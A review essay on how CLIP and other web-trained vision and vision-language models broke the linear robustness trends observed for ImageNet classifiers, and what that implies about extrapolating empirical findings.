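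Some individual tests do show a particular weakness. In one type of attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and may change each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 steps.

| Design | ImageNet model, no attack | CLIP, no attack | ImageNet model, attacked | CLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 59.9% | 57.9% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% | 63.4% | 72.0% | 41.0% |
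| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 42.8% |

The average gap between the two kinds of model grew from 15.7 points to 28.1. When the attacker knew the model's weights, the stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of both kinds to nearly zero, though the ImageNet transformers sometimes kept a few per cent.

CLIP's most distinctive weakness is that written words can mislead it. With the name of a wrong class printed on each picture, CLIP did 34.7% worse than the ImageNet models. CLIP's features respond both to an object and to its written name. This ability lets CLIP classify without labelled examples, but it also causes errors that older classifiers mostly avoid, because ImageNet training does little to teach them to read.

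### More data, fewer failures?

Newer models learn from far more pictures than CLIP did. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They recorded how many correctly classified pictures each model got wrong after a change. Across the models, the failure rate in per cent followed

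$$55.53-3.16\log_{10}(\text{number of training images}).$$

The formula gives a failure rate of about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest, which is 18,000 times as big. Models with ten times as many parameters failed 13.4 percentage points less often. Larger models also tend to have more training data, so some of the effect the formula attributes to data is probably due to model size.

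Most CLIP models failed more often than expected for the amount of data they were trained on. The largest version of the image-only DINOv2 had the best result, 10.3%. SigLIP models came close, but used about 155 times as much data. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that uncurated web data worsens CLIP models' results, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish that.

In this study, "adversarial" is a broad term that includes coloured shapes laid over the picture, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the drawings of ImageNet-R. None of these is a tiny change computed to mislead a particular model, so the trend is weak evidence about the attacks in the previous table.

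Training against such attacks can also make other failures worse. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models, including versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks. These versions scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading handwritten or printed labels, both lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2 did best overall at classification and at outlining objects, and it was comparatively stable when answering questions about pictures. Its training data and method both differ from CLIP's, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

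### Vision-language models and mild distortions

Many current systems pass the output of a web-trained image encoder to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It applied 49 kinds of change to the images at up to three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine models, which answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly on the undistorted images of MMBench, a test of general visual understanding.

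How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how much accuracy these models lost on it. Most mild changes lowered accuracy by a point or less, but a few lowered it much more. Severe darkening reduced it by 1.6 points on average, while a mild blur like that of frosted glass reduced it by 8.1. Artificially enlarging or warping the picture reduced it by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded changes at full strength.

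Larger models were not reliably more robust. The worst drop was 26.3 points for the smallest Qwen model and 29.4 for the largest. Drops were much smaller on MMMU-Pro, a test of expert reasoning, but scores there depended less on the image. Removing it entirely lowered them by only 7 to 17 points, compared with 44 to 51 on MMBench.

The models in the study are still sensitive to these distortions despite training on large amounts of web data. The study includes no models trained only on ImageNet, so it can't show whether web training made the models more or less sensitive.

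### Misleading cues after web training

Web training also leaves models open to spurious correlations. Yang, Lee and colleagues built the benchmark in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) from 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy. After people checked each candidate, the team generated new pictures with and without the cue. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

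None of the 15 models did better than guessing on the original pictures. The best two got 37.9%, against 40.7% for random answers, though the same models got more than 70% of ordinary questions right. The scores were low partly because the questions were selected from those that had already misled GPT-4o, which scored 15.3%. But the misleading cues also fooled other companies' models. Warning the models about these cues helped considerably and raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run.

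The 124 questions came from a pool of 55,911, a rate of about one in 450. The strict checks must have removed many real cases, so this rate is a minimum for how often such cues misled GPT-4o. Still, the benchmark collects rare failures. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how today's best models would do.

A more recent study measured how much each model relies on a cue and then used that to predict errors elsewhere. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested 40 open vision-language models with questions about whether an object is in the picture. They edited 100 photographs to remove an object but leave its usual companions, for example a mouse missing from a desk with a keyboard and a screen. A model's reliance on the scene is its error rate when asked about the removed object, minus its error rate for an unrelated object that is also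 absent. Their prediction for a new set of pictures is

$$\text{error}=\text{ordinary error}+\text{reliance}\times\text{share of misleading questions},$$

with one such product for each cue.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 40%, while model B has an ordinary error of 15% and a reliance of 10%. If a tenth of the questions are misleading, the predicted error is 14% for A and 16% for B. If half are misleading, it is 30% for A and 20% for B. Which model is better depends on how many misleading questions the application involves, so you can't tell from ordinary accuracy alone.

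Among 18 real models, error on random objects was almost unrelated to how often the models falsely reported objects that the scene suggested (rank correlation −0.15). Reliance on pasted words, measured in the same way, predicted which models real stickers would fool (rank correlation 0.93 on nine models not used to design the method).

Mohammad and Younis preregistered a harder test, using new pictures and mostly misleading questions. On two image collections, choosing a model by the formula instead of by ordinary error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third, the predicted improvement did not appear. The method also needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples to calibrate the detector that estimates the share of misleading questions.

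Web-trained models do follow trends, but each trend holds within a group of models with similar training and changes when the training changes. Language models only had to share pretraining text for their losses to follow the same trend, while the spectral statistics also depended on architecture and training method. None of these studies provides a general way to tell which group a new model belongs to before testing it.

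## What does the break show about extrapolating robustness findings?

In July 2020, Taori and colleagues predicted that robustness on real data "will likely require new algorithmic ideas". About six months later, CLIP was far above their trend line, and later experiments traced most of its gain to its training images. The 2020 measurements were accurate, and others have since repeated them. The weak step was extrapolating from them to kinds of model that nobody had tested yet.

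### The evidence in July 2020

Thirty of the models in the 2020 collection had learned from far more data than ImageNet's usual training set. The extra pictures came from Instagram, Flickr (the YFCC collection), OpenImages, Google's internal JFT images, or ImageNet's full collection of 21,841 classes. Among models with more than 76% accuracy on ImageNet, this group supplied the main exceptions on ImageNetV2:

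| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt, several versions | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million JFT pictures | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million JFT pictures | −0.23 |

These gains are small. BN-Inception, an ordinary ImageNet network, also lay 1.0 points above the line. The gains also don't grow with the amount of data. The model with the largest gain was trained on ImageNet's full collection of about 14 million pictures, far fewer than the Instagram models were trained on. The two models that used JFT fell on opposite sides of the line. Taori and colleagues suggested that the variety or quality of the labels might explain such differences.

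Some gains on other test sets were larger. On ImageNet-R, one model trained with extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, though gains varied a lot between models. On the worst-frame video scores, Noisy Student's effective robustness was 2.4 points on one set and 7.4 on the other. But the ImageNet-R results were in an appendix, and the pessimism was based mainly on results from ordinary photographs.

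To isolate the effect of the amount of training data, Taori and colleagues trained models on a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images (about 40,000). In a second experiment, they trained models on only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested them all on the 125 classes the models shared. Accuracy changed in both experiments, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not.

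They acknowledged that random subsets may not imitate the way real datasets grow, and that more data might start to help only once accuracy on familiar pictures is nearly as high as it can get. All their subsets were smaller than ImageNet, so they could not have seen such a turning point. The paper's conclusion was bolder, arguing that even 1,000 times more data fell far short of closing the accuracy gaps and inferring that new algorithms were probably necessary.

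A Google team with similar models, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), was more hopeful. Their paper, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also appeared in July 2020, and they revised it the following March. They pretrained a large ResNet on 1 million to 13 million pictures from ImageNet's full collection, then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 classes. Going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest dataset and longest training cut errors on most of the shifted sets by 20% to 30%. Replacing a ResNet-50 with the larger network cut them by 5% to 20%.

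These results don't contradict those of Taori and colleagues, because a model can make fewer errors on ImageNetV2 and still stay on the line. Under the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, a model that improves from 76% to 82% accuracy on ImageNet should improve from 64.0% to 71.3% on ImageNetV2. It would make a fifth fewer errors on ImageNetV2, but its effective robustness would remain zero.

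Djolonga and colleagues also found that the factors interact. The longest training schedule lowered accuracy unless the network trained on the full 13 million images. An experiment that varies one factor and fixes the others can therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of increasing them all together, as happened with CLIP.

### Many models, one kind of training

Two hundred models sounds like a broad sample, and in most respects it was. The networks ranged from AlexNet to the newest designs, and there were 213 test conditions. But the training data hardly varied. The trend can be written as

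$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=a_T\,\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})+b_T,$$

where $T$ stands for the data a model learned from, including any final round of fine-tuning. All 78 standard models had the same $T$, ImageNet's training set. They fixed $a_T$ and $b_T$ for that one case with great precision, and a thousand more such models would have fixed them more precisely still. No number of them could show how $a_T$ and $b_T$ change when $T$ does.

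Random subsampling has the same limitation, because a random half of ImageNet has the same distribution of images as the whole. Dropping classes changes the content a little more, but the remaining pictures come from the same search engines and annotation procedure. The 30 models with extra data varied $T$ only slightly. As Radford and colleagues pointed out, nearly all the models in the collection had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes most of the effect of the extra data.

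Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend shows the same gap. Part of the explanation is that certain groups of pictures, defined by which of three models get them right, are about equally common in ImageNet and ImageNetV2. They checked 274,560 such groups for 66 models. Adding one more model creates another 12,870 groups that those checks do not cover. Mania and Sra noted that a new model, perhaps one trained on a different dataset, might show that the two distributions are not close after all.

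In the CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues wrote that most studies of how classifiers fail on new data had looked only at models trained on ImageNet, and warned that "it may be a mistake to generalize too far from these initial findings". They asked whether deep learning, ImageNet or some combination of the two caused the failures. It was the right question, but they already had CLIP's results when they published it, so the warning doesn't count as a forecast.

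An experiment that could have revealed the break earlier was feasible. Andreassen and colleagues later tested a network trained on JFT without fine-tuning it on ImageNet, and found as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 as CLIP had. There was also a hint in work on small images. ImageNet models that classify CIFAR-10 images without any CIFAR-10 training do not follow the usual CIFAR-10 line, and Miller and colleagues note that this agrees with the 2020 work that introduced the rebuilt test set CIFAR-10.2. But in 2020 nobody had a good way to classify ImageNet images from text alone. The 2017 system that Radford and colleagues cite for comparison reached only 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet, which gave little reason to expect the 76.2% that CLIP later reached.

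### Was CLIP the new algorithmic idea?

The forecast of 2020 was right if CLIP's method was itself the new idea, but the CLIP paper gives little support for calling the method new. Radford and colleagues say of learning from language that "this is not at all a new idea", and trace it back more than 20 years to work on predicting the words in documents that accompany pictures. The contrastive loss dates from 2016. ConVIRT, a system for medical images, had already used it in 2020 to match pictures with text, and they describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT. CLIP leaves out the pretrained starting weights, one layer, a step that sampled sentences from longer texts, and every alteration of the training pictures except random cropping.

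The CLIP paper calls scale the "crucial difference". ConVIRT and two similar systems had trained for days on 100,000 to 200,000 images. CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs, at least 2,000 times as many.

However, there might have been no result to explain without two of CLIP's design choices. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which was far more efficient than predicting the captions word by word, and Radford and colleagues considered efficiency the key to training at this scale. Building its classifier from class names also let CLIP skip ImageNet training altogether, which turned out to matter a great deal.

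But they only made the data usable and did not produce the robustness themselves. Fang and colleagues got about the same robustness from an ordinary classifier trained on web pictures, while contrastive training on ImageNet's own pictures gave little or nothing. So CLIP's approach was not what most readers of the 2020 paper would have understood by a new algorithmic idea. In the second half of their forecast, which is quoted less often, Taori and colleagues also called for a better understanding of how training data affects robustness, and this describes the next two years of research fairly well.

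### Reading the break as a refutation

Taori and colleagues wrote that larger datasets brought gains that were "small and inconsistent", without limiting the claim to models fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP's gains were large and consistent, and its 5.9 points on ImageNetV2 were nearly three times the previous record. Within a year, anyone who had relied on the 2020 paper to judge how much web data could achieve turned out to have been badly misled. On this reading, the careful wording elsewhere in the paper doesn't matter, because the forecast is the part of a study that other people act on.

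That is a fair verdict on the forecast, but the measurement has held up. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) repeated it with newer networks, comparing 55 models pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet with a baseline of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. Some of the fine-tuned models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but the highest value for any of them on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points. After four years of better pretraining, models whose last step was fine-tuning on ImageNet had still not beaten the 2.1 points from 2020.

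The 2024 paper cites this as a sign that pretraining alone may not be enough to deal with certain kinds of failure. This inference is similar to the one made in 2020 and needs the same caution. All 55 models had been fine-tuned, so their results can't show what pretraining achieves without fine-tuning.

### Reading it as a regularity with a condition

On another view, CLIP did not refute the trend. The line describes models whose final training was on ImageNet, and CLIP was not one of them, so it did not have to fall on the line. Miller and colleagues limited their conjecture to models trained on the in-distribution data for this reason.

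The best evidence for this view, and against a mere coincidence between CLIP and the break, is that the condition works in both directions. Without ImageNet training, the JFT network, an older kind of model, rose above the line. Training a linear probe on ImageNet put CLIP back on the line for ImageNetV2. Similarly, ImageNet models are off the CIFAR-10 line before fine-tuning and on it afterwards.

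Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set without further training. Both were only slightly above the usual line, and below ImageNet models used in the same way, although CLIP's training set has about 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet. So the size of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet's shifts does not carry over, even to another set of everyday objects. A model not trained on the task's own data can leave the line, but how far depends on what it did train on, and more pictures do not guarantee a bigger departure.

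The danger of this reading is that it can explain any failed trend, because somebody can always find a condition that changed and add it to the statement afterwards. Adding a condition is justified if it predicts something new, and this one did at least once. Radford and colleagues noted that a 2020 study of question answering had found little sign of effective robustness, and they wondered whether zero-shot language models would behave differently, as CLIP had. A year later, Awadalla and colleagues found that they did.

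The condition has also given mixed results. On wildlife camera pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet stay on a higher line even after fine-tuning on the task's own data. For language models, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that fine-tuned models from several families share one line despite their different pretraining text. This result is an exception to the lesson people had drawn from CLIP, that pretraining data affects effective robustness. The paper's conclusion calls the result intriguing because it goes against what was by then common wisdom.

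### Reading it as a failure of the measure

The most sceptical reading is that there was no break. ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure how well CLIP performs on data like its training data, and Shi and colleagues showed that the verdict on which model is more robust reverses when the reference test set is drawn from the web model's data instead. On this reading, researchers spent years trying to explain a measure that stopped being meaningful once the training data changed.

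The word "robust" does need a stated reference whenever models differ in their training data, but the break also appears in plain accuracies, which need no baseline. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large pretrained models, reports that CLIP and a standard ResNet-50 both get 76% on ImageNet, but CLIP gets 6 points more on ImageNetV2 and 35 points more on ImageNet-Sketch. Someone who used ImageNet scores to choose between them for classifying sketches could have chosen the much less accurate one.

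The proposed repair also preserves more of the earlier findings than the sceptical reading suggests. The plane that Shi and colleagues fitted with two reference tests is again a regularity, now with training data as a variable. Models also still differ on the new measure. For LAION-trained CLIP models after WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, average effective robustness was 8.3 points with one reference and 4.7 with two, including 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues don't treat this as a real gain, because averaging weights may change what should count as the model's training distribution, and nobody knows how to define that for an averaged model.

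The conditional reading explains more of the evidence than the other two, particularly the return to the line after fine-tuning. The refutation is right about the forecast, and the sceptical reading is right about the vocabulary.

### What carried over

Some of the 2020 findings turned out to apply to classifiers in general, and others only to classifiers trained on ImageNet.

| Finding in 2020 | How it fared with web-trained models |
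|---|---|
| Robustness comparisons should control for ID accuracy | Still needed, but the choice of ID test can change the answer |
| Training data is the main way off the line | Confirmed, with much larger effects |
| Architecture matters little | Mostly confirmed, with exceptions on some test sets |
| Robustness to synthetic shifts barely predicts robustness to natural ones | Consistent with CLIP, which gained on natural shifts but had no advantage on synthetic ones |
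| A better ImageNet score brings a better score on other photographs | True among models with the same training data, unreliable between groups |
| More data brings only small gains | Wrong for zero-shot models, still true on ImageNetV2 after fine-tuning |
| Progress will probably need new algorithms | Mostly wrong |

The advice to control for accuracy is easy to overlook. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* defines effective robustness as the gap between ID and OOD performance, which is simpler than the original definition but not equivalent to it. On the baseline from Andreassen and colleagues, an ordinary model with 60% ImageNet accuracy loses 12.9 points on ImageNetV2, and one with 80% loses 11.2. The second model looks more robust because its gap is smaller, although both models are exactly on the baseline.

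The findings that survived concerned factors that Taori and colleagues had varied widely. They tested dozens of architectures, so the claim that architecture matters little had been checked many times, and they had many synthetic shifts to compare with natural ones. The claims that failed concerned the training data, which came mainly from one source, with a few others, and training nearly always ended on ImageNet. In hindsight, counting the different training sets used without ImageNet fine-tuning would have been a better way to judge how well supported the forecast was than counting models.

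A robustness trend can be extrapolated to new test data with the same kind of model, or to new kinds of model with the same test data. Miller and colleagues think that when a linear trend appears for one shift, it is reasonable to expect it for similar shifts. They had several examples, such as four different collections that each gave a linear trend for CIFAR-10 models. But success on new test data is no evidence that a trend will hold for new kinds of model, and the extrapolation to new kinds of model is what failed. Miller and colleagues said the trend's practical uses depend on whether it holds for the models in question.

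### Lessons that others have drawn

After CLIP, researchers became more optimistic about pretraining. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* contrasts CLIP's gains with the small effects of adversarial training and larger models. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) compared seven pretrained models and five training methods on five datasets, and concluded that better pretraining can substantially improve robustness. With a suitable pretrained model, ordinary training on altered images was hard to beat.

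Both conclusions are reasonable for the cases they cover, but they can lead to the opposite mistake of assuming that pretraining solves every distribution shift. ImageNetV2 after fine-tuning is one counterexample, and CLIP's poor accuracy on drawings when its training data contained almost none is another. The 2021 survey predicted that pretraining would leave some shifts unsolved, including extrapolation across time, where facts change and a model can't learn the new ones from older data, however varied.

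The talk *The emerging science of benchmarks* (Hardt, 2024) discusses the external validity of model rankings, meaning whether the order of models on one test holds on another. ImageNet models ranked almost the same on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, but the order of CLIP and Noisy Student reversed on five of seven shifts. A later book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), covers objections to benchmarks that include overfitting to test sets and the many reasons why results may not transfer to the real world. CLIP adds a less familiar problem, because the old results did transfer to new pictures but did not describe the new models.

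Underspecification is another reason for caution. A pipeline is underspecified when the training data and the usual test don't determine how a model will behave elsewhere. Miller and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues (2020) among those who found that models with similar ID performance can differ in OOD performance. The straight line seemed to show that this was not much of a problem for ImageNet, since models with the same score did equally well on new photographs. That may have been true only because the models had learned from the same pictures in similar ways. When CLIP was added to the comparison, models with the same ImageNet score of 76% could have very different scores on the same shifted set.

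### How much can one episode show?

The CLIP case is a single episode, and it is well known because the trend broke. Some other robustness findings still hold, such as the finding that adversarial attacks defeat web-trained models, but people rarely write about a finding because it kept holding. So the case can show how a precise and widely replicated trend may fail, but not how often that happens. Estimating a rate would require listing findings in advance and checking them all after the next change in training.

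The break has at least one precedent. Taori and colleagues mention Swag, a test of common sense in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence. Its builders had filtered out questions that existing models could answer. At publication, the best model got 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, got 86%. Here too, a limit of the models at the time looked like a difficulty of the task, and pretraining quickly removed it. The break in ImageNetV2's trend is more surprising, though, because Swag's questions had been selected against particular models and ImageNetV2's pictures had not.

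Both cases also come from tasks with fixed answers and a simple score. In image classification, researchers could test hundreds of models on the same pictures, fit a line and notice a departure of six points. Where there are only a few models to compare, or no agreed measure, a trend could break undetected. There may also be little warning of a break, since Bae and colleagues' study of weight statistics found that a trend changed direction between text and protein models with the same basic design and training method.
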